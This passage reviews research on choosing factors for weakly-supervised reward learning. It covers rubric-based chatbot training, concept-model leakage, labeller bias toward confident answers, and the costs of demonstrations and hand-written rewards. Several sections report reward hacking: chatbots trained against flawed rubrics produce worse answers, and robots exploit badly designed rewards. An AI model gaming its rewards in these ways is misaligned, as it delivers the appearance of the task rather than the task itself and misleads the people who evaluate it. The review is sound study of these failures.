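A system can learn its factors almost perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the expert chose the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues warn of two such mistakes in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*. They expect the robot to take longer to learn some tasks if the user ignores a factor that matters. They worry more about spurious factors, because these may leave the robot "blinded" to parts of the world. They didn't test either claim, and they leave automatic detection of spurious factors to future work.

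Their reward formula suggests that an omission can be just as serious. Suppose the user of the pushing robot marks only the blue object's left-to-right position. Once that position is right, the robot gets the full reward even if the object is much too far away, and more practice won't correct that. A spurious factor does harm by competing with the real one. If the user also marks the hand, and the object is 0.2 from its goal while the hand is 1.0 from its own, the reward is −(0.04 + 1.0). The robot can gain 25 times as much by moving its hand into place as by moving the object.

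A list can also contain factors that vary together with something else in the data, or that labellers confuse with something else. The table gives an example of each fault.

| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant factor is missing | The list includes door angle but not damage to the handle | Scores rise while users become less satisfied |
| An irrelevant factor is included | The list includes hand position for a robot that only has to move an object | The robot works on something nobody requested |
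| Two factors always vary together | The robot is holding the object in every picture | The system fails when the two come apart |
| A factor is a stand-in for something else | Workers judge accuracy by how confident an answer sounds | Labels change with the tone while the facts stay the same |

### Missing and loosely worded factors

The clearest evidence about missing factors comes from chatbots trained on rubrics. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that an AI model wrote for a question about the capital of France. It checked only whether the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. Another rubric asked for a definition of convergence but didn't say what a correct definition had to include, and a wrong one passed. A chatbot trained on such a rubric is likely to find these gaps.

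*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how training against rubrics can make a chatbot's answers worse. A small chatbot was trained on medical questions, with an AI model grading its answers against a rubric for each question. Three stronger models then compared its answers with its answers from before training. They rated the trained chatbot better on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but rated the original better on 78.4% when not given them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

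The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to correctness and to things it should avoid. An expert can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76.1% of the weight goes to things an answer should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation, not a proven cause. Their judges were AI models, so we don't know whether patients or doctors would have preferred the original chatbot as often.

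A team should rule out bad labels before it blames its list of factors. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained the chatbot with a weaker grader. During training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that this grader had newly marked as satisfied, from 39% to 65%. With the better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Better grading roughly halved the loss in overall quality but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that the rubrics were also flawed.

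A list can also include the right factor but give it too little weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a reward adds up separate criteria, an answer can make up for missing a critical one by satisfying easier ones. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that recommends a dangerous dose could still score 90%.

Yang and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. An AI model writes a deliberately bad answer that satisfies every criterion. In separate steps, the same model confirms that the fault is real and revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics. The number of criteria hardly changed. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model described possible faults without writing an answer that contained them.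 Human experts could use the same exercise, because it is probably easier to notice what a list of criteria lacks after trying to write a bad answer that meets them all. The automated version can only find faults that an AI judge recognises as faults.

### Missing information that reaches the system anyway

A system can perform well despite a missing factor, which makes the omission hard to detect. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which score an example on named concepts (equivalent to factors) and then make a prediction from those scores. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information that the concept labels don't contain.

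Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built an artificial example with three independent yes-or-no factors. The outcome is positive if at least two of them are "yes". They measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a model has the true labels for only two factors. If those labels match, they settle the outcome. If they differ, the third factor decides it and the model has to guess. Half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones are of this uncertain kind, so both examples in a comparison are uncertain a quarter of the time:

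$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875.$$

A concept bottleneck model trained with labels for the same two factors reached an accuracy of 0.999. Its scores were continuous, so two examples could both count as "yes" on the first factor, with scores such as 0.81 and 0.93, while the difference between those scores carried information about the third factor. Anyone who looked only at the final accuracy would have concluded that two factors were enough.

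Leakage can also make irrelevant factors look useful. Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a model to score the remaining pictures on whether they showed a 4 and whether they showed a 5. The correct answer was always no. A second model still used those scores to tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because how much a digit resembles a 4 is a clue to which digit it is.

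Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists are usually incomplete, partly since it is hard to know in advance which concepts later tasks will need. If the list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that relies strictly on the list will have trouble recognising reptiles. This is a good reason to let a finished system use extra information. But a team testing whether its list is complete has to prevent leakage, or the system's accuracy will hide any gaps.

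Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing predictions from continuous scores with those from yes-or-no values. If the continuous scores do much better, the list of concepts may be irrelevant or need refinement. In another test, used in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers give each training example the concept labels of a different example and retrain the model. The labels then contain no information about the picture, so a model that relies only on their meaning should do no better than chance, and higher accuracy indicates leakage.

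### Factors that the data or the labellers don't separate

In Lee and colleagues' lifting tasks, a held object moves with the robot's hand. If every picture showed the object in the hand, the questions "In which picture is the object higher?" and "In which is the hand higher?" would have the same answer for every pair of pictures. An encoder could track the hand, which takes up more of the picture, and still match every label about the object. The robot could then earn its reward by raising an empty hand.

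The team needs pictures in which the two factors differ, because more labels on the same pictures wouldn't help. Lee and colleagues had many such pictures because the object usually lay on the table. To check for this problem, the team can count how often two questions get the same answer. Answers about unrelated factors should match for about half of the pairs, so if they match for close to 100% or 0%, the team can't use the labels to tell the factors apart.

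People can also merge factors that are separate in the data. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark chatbot answers for ten kinds of error. Some of the answers had been written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no more likely to be false. Workers still marked these answers as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions, although the instructions told them to judge each error separately. The researchers suspect that workers form an overall impression first and that it influences how they judge the individual errors.

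#### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told chatbots to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers without seeing these instructions, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
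|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the most errors in the cautious answers, while the researchers found the most in the authoritative ones. Training a chatbot on the crowd's labels for "factual accuracy" could therefore make it sound more confident and be wrong more often. The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so a clear definition of the factor wasn't enough to prevent this.

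The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their rates are rough, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance. Confidence also affected ratings of overall quality, which had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, so preference labels would not have avoided the problem.

To find a stand-in, a team can change only the factor, or only the suspected stand-in, and see whether the label changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this with a small AI judge that graded medical answers. They reversed the meaning of a criterion and kept the answer the same, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one chatbot's answers and 32.2% for another's. Larger judges may do better, and some of the reversed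 criteria may have been faulty. But the test takes little effort, and it would work equally well with human labellers.

### Why agreement isn't enough

When labellers disagree, an obvious response is to clarify the questions until they agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this also brings AI judges' scores closer to people's. Five judges from three companies scored news summaries, medical answers and casual conversations. Han and Kim then had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the clauses of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. They used no human labels until the final comparison.

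For the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The correlation between the judges' rankings and those of human experts was 0.501 before the clarifications and 0.494 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote other clauses instead, agreement among the judges hardly changed, but the correlation with experts was 0.516. On the medical answers and conversations, the clarifications had no clear effect on agreement among the judges or with experts.

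Disagreement among the judges can show that a clause has two possible readings, but not which one people had in mind. If the editor picks the wrong reading, the judges will apply the wrong standard more consistently. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Three of the five judges, including the one that rewrote the clauses, were Claude models, so a more varied panel might give different results.

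High agreement shows that a question is clear, but the team needs other evidence that the factor belongs on the list. For example, workers would agree almost perfectly about which of two rooms is brighter, but their answers would be useless to a robot that only has to open doors. Agreement also can't reveal a missing factor, because workers haven't answered any questions about it.

### Checking a list against results

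Suppose a robot brings coffee to a table. An expert has chosen two factors: how close the cup ends up to the requested spot, and how fast the robot is. The team uses the workers' combined comparisons to give each attempt a 1 (high) or a 0 (low) on each factor. The robot's owner separately rates every attempt from 0 to 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Attempt | Close | Fast | Owner's rating | Predicted rating | Residual |
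|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | −2 |

**Compare the factors with an outcome that wasn't labelled.** The team looks for the weights that best predict the owner's ratings from the two factors, and gets

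$$\text{rating} = 4 + 3\times\text{close} + 0\times\text{fast}.$$

The residual is the actual rating minus the prediction. The two factors account for 53% of the variance in the ratings, but the residuals are more informative. Attempts 5 and 6 have the same scores on both factors, so any choice of weights would predict the same rating for both, yet the owner rated them four points apart. Either the owner's ratings are erratic or the list is missing a factor. To find out which, the team can ask the owner to rate the same attempts again later. If the ratings hardly change, a factor is probably missing.

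Testing the chosen factors requires an outcome measured independently of them. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from workers who had just checked answers for specific errors and from workers who hadn't. The first group's ratings followed those errors more closely, so a list of factors can look better than it is if the same people label the factors and give the overall ratings. Lee and colleagues measured their robots' success independently of the workers' labels, using the true distance between the object and its goal. But this distance was calculated from the same factors that the user had marked, so it couldn't have revealed a missing one.

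A team can test whether a factor matters by retraining without it. In the coffee example, removing closeness makes the best prediction 5.5 for every attempt, so closeness clearly matters. Removing speed leaves the predictions unchanged, which suggests that speed is irrelevant. With a real robot, the team would retrain it without each factor in turn and compare how satisfied users are with the results. This is expensive, but a quicker version uses only the ratings. Hosking and colleagues recalculated the weights of their error types, leaving out one type at a time, and the remaining weights barely changed.

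If two factors vary together, dropping either one may make no difference because the other takes its place, so the team should also try dropping both. Leakage can also make a factor look dispensable if the remaining scores carry its information, so repeating the test with yes-or-no values is safer.

**Workers can report factors that the researchers left out.** Hosking and colleagues gave workers a text field for any other factors that had influenced their overall rating. In the coffee example, someone might write "coffee all over the table" about attempts 6 and 8. A text field is easy to add, but somebody has to read the replies, and workers can only report what a layperson notices. They also won't report stand-ins they don't know they are using, since few people would write that they believed an answer because it sounded confident.

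**Have an expert review the cases where the factors and the overall judgement differ.** The expert doesn't need to watch every recording, only those with large residuals, along with similar attempts for comparison. Here the expert watches attempts 5 to 8 and sees that the robot spilled the coffee in 6 and 8. With spilling on the list, the best formula becomes

$$\text{rating} = 4 + 3\times\text{close} + 2\times\text{fast} - 4\times\text{spilled},$$

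which predicts all eight ratings exactly. Speed turns out to be worth two points. It had looked irrelevant because half of the fast attempts ended in a spill, and the four points lost in each of those cancelled the benefit of speed. If the team had removed speed from the list after the previous check, it would have discarded a factor that the owner cares about.

The expert should also review some cases where the factors and the overall judgement agree, since both can be wrong in the same way. For example, an owner may give a high rating to an attempt that overheated the robot's motor. For chatbots, the sample should include requests the system should refuse, because the model-written rubrics in RubricBench did worst on these.

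Someone who searches through residuals can nearly always find a new factor that fits them, especially when there are only eight attempts. The team therefore needs to collect new attempts, have workers label them for spills, and check whether the new formula predicts the owner's ratings better than the old one.

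## Comparing the cost with demonstrations

For a single simple task, recording demonstrations can cost less than collecting weak labels. Labels are more likely to save money when one set serves many tasks, or when a robot would otherwise need hundreds of demonstrations.

### What a robot demonstration costs

*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of the time demonstrations take. It recorded 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a towel, on a remote-controlled two-armed robot. Each demonstration took 36 to 65 seconds of the operator's time, but the recording lasted only 11 to 28 seconds. The operator spent the rest pausing and putting the objects back.

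To estimate labour costs in North America, the researchers had an AI model combine their own records with a web survey. They assumed that an operator earns $40 an hour, that supervision and quality checks add 45%, and that a team discards a quarter of its recordings. Processing adds $0.30 for each recording the team keeps. If an attempt takes $t$ seconds, the cost in dollars is

$$\text{cost per usable demonstration} = \frac{40 \times 1.45}{0.75} \times \frac{t}{3600} + 0.30.$$

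This gives $1.07 for the fastest task and $1.70 for the slowest. The paper instead reports a cost of about $290 per hour of usable footage, with a range of $190 to $520 under other assumptions. Neither figure includes the robot, the room, the setup or the operator's training. A Chinese supplier quoted about $117 an hour for the full service, less than half the estimated North American cost of labour alone.

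The choice of wage makes a large difference. *SUN* (2026) prices remote control at $7.25 an hour, less than a fifth of the other study's $40. Even at that wage, the paper calculates that an automated system becomes cheaper than a human operator after 16 to 57 successful demonstrations, depending on the task. At the higher wage, this would happen sooner.

Estimates of operator time are more consistent. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets, so 150 demonstrations take two hours. But some teams need a second person. For *Duet* (2026), the team's most experienced operator controlled the robots, and an assistant sometimes reset the workspace between attempts. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) counts two people for every session, which brings the rate down to 38 demonstrations per person-hour,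 or 95 seconds of labor each.

Equipment affects the quality of demonstrations as well as their price. *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026) notes that the design of the controls strongly affects an operator's precision. Mobile robots are especially hard to operate because the operator has to both drive the robot and control its arm.

### Filming people at work

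People are much faster when they do a task with their own hands than when they control a robot remotely. The virtual try-on paper reports 214 human videos per person-hour, over five times the rate for remote control, and the person needs only a fixed camera and no operator training. In *RoboPaint* (2026), remote control took 2.57 times as long as human demonstration for a basic pick-and-place task, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder ones. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports an average difference of about five times. Hand-held devices can also record demonstrations without a robot, though someone still has to perform every one.

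A robot can't directly copy a human hand, so these videos have to be converted. The virtual try-on paper describes RoboTryOn, a system that redraws the person in a video as a robot and estimates the robot's movements. The table shows how well a robot did on four pick-and-place tasks after training on different data.

| Training data for each task | Person-hours for all four tasks | Success rate |
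|---|---|---|
| 50 remote-controlled demonstrations | 5.26 | 47.3% |
| 50 human videos | 0.93 | 35.7% |
| 100 human videos | 1.87 | 51.8% |
| 50 of each | 6.20 | 71.4% |

One hundred human videos gave slightly better results than 50 remote-controlled demonstrations and took about a third of the time. But the comparison favors the videos, because RoboTryOn had already learned from the remote-controlled demonstrations of the same four tasks, along with other robot videos. A team with no robot recordings couldn't get the same result in 1.87 hours of work.

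A team doesn't need robot recordings of every task, though. The researchers also tested seven tasks, such as pouring and brushing, for which they had only human videos. The robot succeeded 73.0% of the time when its training included the converted videos, compared with 3.1% when it was trained only on the remote-controlled demonstrations of the first four tasks.

### Demonstrations from crowds and AI agents

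*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* argues that good demonstrations are hard to get from crowds. It cites *RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), but the results in that paper are fairly encouraging. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues built a platform that lets remote workers control a simulated robot arm by moving an iPhone while they watch the arm in a web browser. In 22 hours of use, with several people working at once, contractors made 3,224 attempts at two tasks. The 2,218 successful attempts produced 137.5 hours of recordings.

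In a separate test, eight students sorted objects into bins nearly as fast with a phone (90 seconds on average) as with a specialised virtual-reality controller (79 seconds), and much faster than with a keyboard (151 seconds). So crowds can supply some demonstrations, but nearly a third of the contractors' attempts failed. Simulation also made the work easier to share out, since nobody had to reset real objects or wait for a robot.

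Collecting demonstrations on real robots is slower. *DROID* (2024) contains 76,000 recordings, or 350 hours, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings, and took 12 months to collect. At $290 an hour, labour for a dataset of this size would cost about $100,000, not including moving robots between buildings.

AI agents can now produce demonstrations too. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, a coding agent starts from one real recording, builds a simulation of the scene and writes a program that performs the task. A video model then makes the simulated recordings look real. One hundred demonstrations of a task cost $106 on average. Robots trained on them succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on the same number of human-controlled demonstrations. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured lighting, the scores were 87 and 46. The method works only for tasks a simulator can reproduce, and the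 researchers tested it on one type of robot.

AI models can produce some demonstrations, which weakens the original case for weak labels because the cost of a demonstration no longer always depends on human labour. But AI models can make labels cheaper too, so a team should compare the cost of automated labels with that of automated demonstrations.

### Writing an answer or comparing two

For a chatbot, a demonstration is an example of a good answer to a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used both demonstrations and comparisons to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons by ranking several answers to the same prompt. The training data had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000.

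Each ranking of four to nine answers produced 6 to 36 comparisons, and the rankings together produced at least 198,000.

These comparisons provide less information than the same number of independent ones would, because the same answers appear in many pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They got better results by keeping the pairs from each ranking together during training. The comparisons also depended on the demonstrations, since most of the answers that contractors ranked came from models already trained on those demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues don't report what either kind of data cost.

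*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written answer and $0.67 for a human comparison. It describes the ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1, but these figures give a range of 1.5:1 to 0.75:1. Writing a short answer may cost no more than comparing two, because the person comparing them has to read both. The cost difference is probably larger for long answers that only a professional could write.

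The researchers trained small open models more than 1,000 times to find out how to divide a fixed budget. The training runs covered four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The main experiments assumed that one written answer cost the same as one comparison.

| Total number of examples | What worked best |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Written answers only |
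| 1,000 to 10,000 | Written answers first, then a growing share of comparisons |
| Over 10,000 | Mostly comparisons, after some written answers |

At $0.67 per example, reaching the first threshold costs about $670. On larger budgets, a poor choice of the proportion of written answers can be expensive. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written answers.

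Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often replied with a single word or number, and even 10,000 comparisons didn't reliably teach it to show its working in the required format. Training first on written answers, using less than 10% of the budget, raised scores by 15 to 20% on tests such as school mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that their method of learning from comparisons discourages large changes from a model's starting behaviour, so it helps to change that behaviour first with a few written answers.

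The researchers also varied the price of a written answer relative to a comparison, from ten times as much to a fifth as much. Written answers kept their advantage only on small budgets or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. These results are for overall preference labels, so they don't show how well comparisons of separate factors would have done.

The same purchased data can also serve as both comparisons and demonstrations. Banerjee and colleagues first trained their models to imitate the preferred answer in each pair, then trained them on the comparisons. This makes sense only if the preferred answers are good enough to imitate.

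### A budget for one pushing task

The simplest pushing task in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* has one object and four factors, and only the object's two coordinates are relevant. About 1,024 labelled pairs were enough, and seven votes on each question keep label noise below 5% if workers are right 80% of the time. The team would have to buy

$$1{,}024 \times 2 \times 7 = 14{,}336 \text{ answers.}$$

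At an assumed five seconds each, these take about 20 hours and cost $239 at $12 an hour, before any platform fee.

The team also needs an expert to choose the factors. Suppose this person spends four hours, at $75 an hour, listing the factors, wording the questions, running a pilot and checking some of the answers. The robot still needs to practice, even with the labels. For a real robot, suppose a technician paid $40 an hour supervises ten hours of practice and puts the object back when necessary.

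The RoboTryOn researchers used 50 remote-controlled demonstrations for each task of picking up an object and placing it in a container. These tasks are harder than pushing, since the robot has to grasp the object. The table prices the operators' time at $40 an hour.

| Item | Hours of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14,336 crowd answers | 19.9 | $239 |
| Choosing and testing the factors (assumed) | 4 | $300 |
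| Supervising the robot's practice (assumed) | 10 | $400 |
| **Total for weak labels** | **33.9** | **$939** |
| **50 demonstrations** | **1.3** | **$53** |

The demonstrations are far cheaper, even though the operators earn more than three times as much as the crowd workers. Doubling the number of demonstrations to 100 would raise their cost to $105, less than half the cost of the crowd answers.

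The most important assumption is that 50 demonstrations are enough. The RoboTryOn researchers started with a general-purpose robot model already trained on many other recordings, while Lee and colleagues' robots started from scratch. The robots in the RoboTurk experiments also started from scratch, and they did best with 1,000 demonstrations per task. At 38 demonstrations per person-hour, collecting 1,000 would take 26 hours and cost $1,053, more than the budget for weak labels. Those robots also practised in simulation for one or two days, so the demonstrations didn't replace practice. Lee and colleagues' expectation was more reasonable in 2020 than it is for a team that can start from a pretrained model.

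The number of tasks could also reverse the result, because the same labels let a user request any position for the object. Demonstrations for 18 tasks would cost $947 if each task needed its own 50. If the robot practised in simulation without supervision, weak labels would become cheaper at 11 tasks. But different positions for one object may not need separate sets of demonstrations, since an operator could push the object somewhere different each time.

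More accurate workers would help less. If they were right 95% of the time, the team could ask each question once and pay $34 for 2,048 answers, less than the demonstrations cost. But the assumed expert time and practice would still bring the total to $734.

Lee and colleagues' prediction was about expert effort, however, which doesn't include crowd workers' time. Fifty demonstrations take two people about 40 minutes. If only one of them needs special skill, choosing the factors must take less than 40 minutes for weak labels to save expert time on this task. That seems achievable for pushing one object, especially without a pilot, but not for most of the projects in which experts had to define less obvious factors. Demonstrations also take expert time that isn't counted here, such as preparing the robot and training operators.

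The comparison also doesn't hold quality constant. The robot succeeded 47.3% of the time after 50 demonstrations of each task, while Lee and colleagues measured how far the object ended up from its goal. Someone would have to train the same robot both ways to learn which method gives better results for the money.

### What each kind of data leaves out

A comparison of two pictures can show that the object is further to the right in one of them, but not how to move it there, so the robot has to learn that through practice. This is feasible for pushing, because a robot that moves its arm at random will sometimes bump into the object, and its reward rises whenever the object gets closer to the goal.

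Other tasks are much harder to complete by chance. Mandlekar and colleagues tested robots on placing a can in the correct bin and fitting a nut onto a peg, rewarding them only for completing the task. Without demonstrations, the robots scored zero on both. The researchers then let them start practice attempts from points in recorded demonstrations, so some attempts began close to success. With 1,000 demonstrations, average scores rose to 641 and 775 out of 1,000, though results varied widely between training runs.

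Demonstrations usually contain only successes, so a reward model that learns from them has little basis for judging a failure. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) gives an example with the reward model Robometer, which had learned from some failures, but not from failures at the tasks in this study. In one recording of a cup-stacking task, Robometer estimated that the task was about half done before the robot had moved a cup, because some cups were already stacked. When a robot practised with Robometer's rewards, its success rate on this task fell from 45% to 5%.

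The researchers then retrained Robometer on recordings that included failures. A person or a simulator scored how much of the task each attempt had completed. Across three tasks, robots that practised with the retrained versions succeeded 60 to 73% of the time on average, compared with 40% for those that used the original. The retrained versions had also learned from new successful demonstrations, so the failures may not account for the whole improvement.

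Failures can be cheap to collect. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues got the best average result with the most expensive method, which was to physically guide the robot's arm through each failure and then replay the movement for the camera. Simulated failures and videos of people failing on purpose were much cheaper and worked nearly as well.

A team that records demonstrations already has some failed attempts, which it would normally discard. The RoboTurk dataset left out 1,006 of them. Crowd workers could have compared these with each other and with the successful attempts, for example by judging which attempt left the nut closer to the peg.

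## Comparing the cost with writing a reward

Besides naming the relevant factors, an expert who writes a reward function has to set thresholds and choose how much weight to give each factor relative to the others. The expert also has to fix the reward whenever the robot finds a way to score highly without doing the task.

### Writing and repairing a reward for a door

In a hypothetical example, an expert wants a robot arm to open a door within 200 steps. The robot has to hold the handle to open the door, so the expert gives it 1 point for each step its hand is on the handle. It gets another 50 points when the door opens past 1.35 radians, which ends the attempt.

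If opening the door takes 40 steps, a robot that does the task earns 40 + 50 = 90 points. A robot that grips the handle and never moves earns almost 200, so training will teach the robot to grip the handle and stay still.

A bigger bonus for success doesn't fix the reward. With a bonus of 500 points, a robot scores 540 by opening the door at once and 700 by first holding the handle for 160 steps, so it will wait until the last moment to open the door.

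The expert could reward movement instead, at 100 points for each radian that the door opens. If closing the door costs nothing, the robot can swing it back and forth and earn 50 points for every half-radian swing. Ten swings earn 500 points, compared with 135 for opening the door once. The robot therefore has to lose points when the door closes:

$$r_t = 100\,(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t) + 10\,(d_t-d_{t+1}).$$

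Here $\theta$ is the door angle and $d$ is the distance from the hand to the handle in metres. Over a whole attempt, the steps in between cancel out and the total is

$$100\,(\theta_{\text{end}}-\theta_{\text{start}}) + 10\,(d_{\text{start}}-d_{\text{end}}).$$

A robot that starts half a metre away and opens the door earns 135 + 5 = 140 points, and neither waiting nor swinging the door adds anything.

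The robot might still wrench the door open and damage the handle, so the expert adds a penalty for force. Suppose a gentle opening takes 20 newtons for 40 steps and a violent one takes 100 newtons for 5 steps. At 0.2 points per newton per step, the gentle opening loses 160 points, which is more than the robot can earn, and the violent one loses only 100. A smaller penalty per newton doesn't help, because the gentle opening still loses more points than the violent one. The expert needs a threshold. If the penalty is 1 point per step for each newton above 30, the gentle opening loses nothing and the violent one loses 350 points.

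The finished reward has three factors, three weights and two thresholds. Before each repair, someone had to train the robot and notice what it was doing wrong. In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, the user of the basic door task lists only door angle, and a fixed formula supplies the reward. The user avoids all of these choices, but partly because the formula covers less of the robot's behavior, and it wouldn't stop the robot from wrenching the door open either.

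### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had written their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers also used trial and error in all eight publications on self-driving cars that described how the reward was designed. These researchers wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the factors until the car drove acceptably.

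Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people write rewards. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour and received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. The rewards were for a simple game on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The player can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

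Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. The researchers had already chosen hunger and thirst as the factors, so the study shows how hard the remaining choices are. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53% submitted one that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid.

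One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranks the four situations sensibly, but the best strategy under this reward was to keep drinking forever. A player that stays at the water and never eats collects 0.3 points on most steps, while a player that walks to food nine steps away has only a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again.

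The first door reward has the same fault, because it repeatedly rewards the robot for being in a good position. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how points add up over time. All the available algorithms could learn from a much simpler reward that gave 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate.

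A reward that works with one algorithm may also fail with another. One participant tried a reward that averaged 138,092 points with a standard algorithm, then submitted one that averaged 1,031 with the same algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards under different learning settings, and the rankings had almost nothing in common. A team that changes its training method may therefore have to tune its reward again.

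The 53% failure rate may not apply to professionals on real projects, because seven participants were undergraduates and an hour is short. On the other hand, a real robot's reward has far more than four numbers. Because the time was fixed, the study can't show how long a correct reward takes to write. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) did time people as they designed rewards for navigation in small grid worlds, and also measured users' effort when planning a robot arm's movements.

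### Comparisons in place of a written reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's preference labels could replace the written reward. While a simulated robot practises, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips and says which clip in each pair is closer to the goal. A network uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward for every moment, so that the clips people prefer have higher totals. The robot trains on those rewards, and the next clips come from its new behaviour.

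With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward across eight tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

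OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a rare direct comparison of the time both methods take. Researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. They spent two hours writing a reward that multiplies the robot's backward rotation by

$$1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,v + 0.05\,b,$$

where $h$ is height, $v$ measures the effort of the joints and $b$ is backward movement. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. This is one anecdote about one task, from researchers who were presenting the comparison method. They also gave the 900 answers themselves, so on this task the method saved an hour of expert time but didn't show that a crowd could take over.

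Nobody had to list factors for the backflip, although the instructions given to contractors can still include them. For a four-legged robot, the researchers told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this worked better than a similar bonus in the hand-written reward. The researchers had noticed that posture mattered, but they didn't have to decide how many points it was worth.

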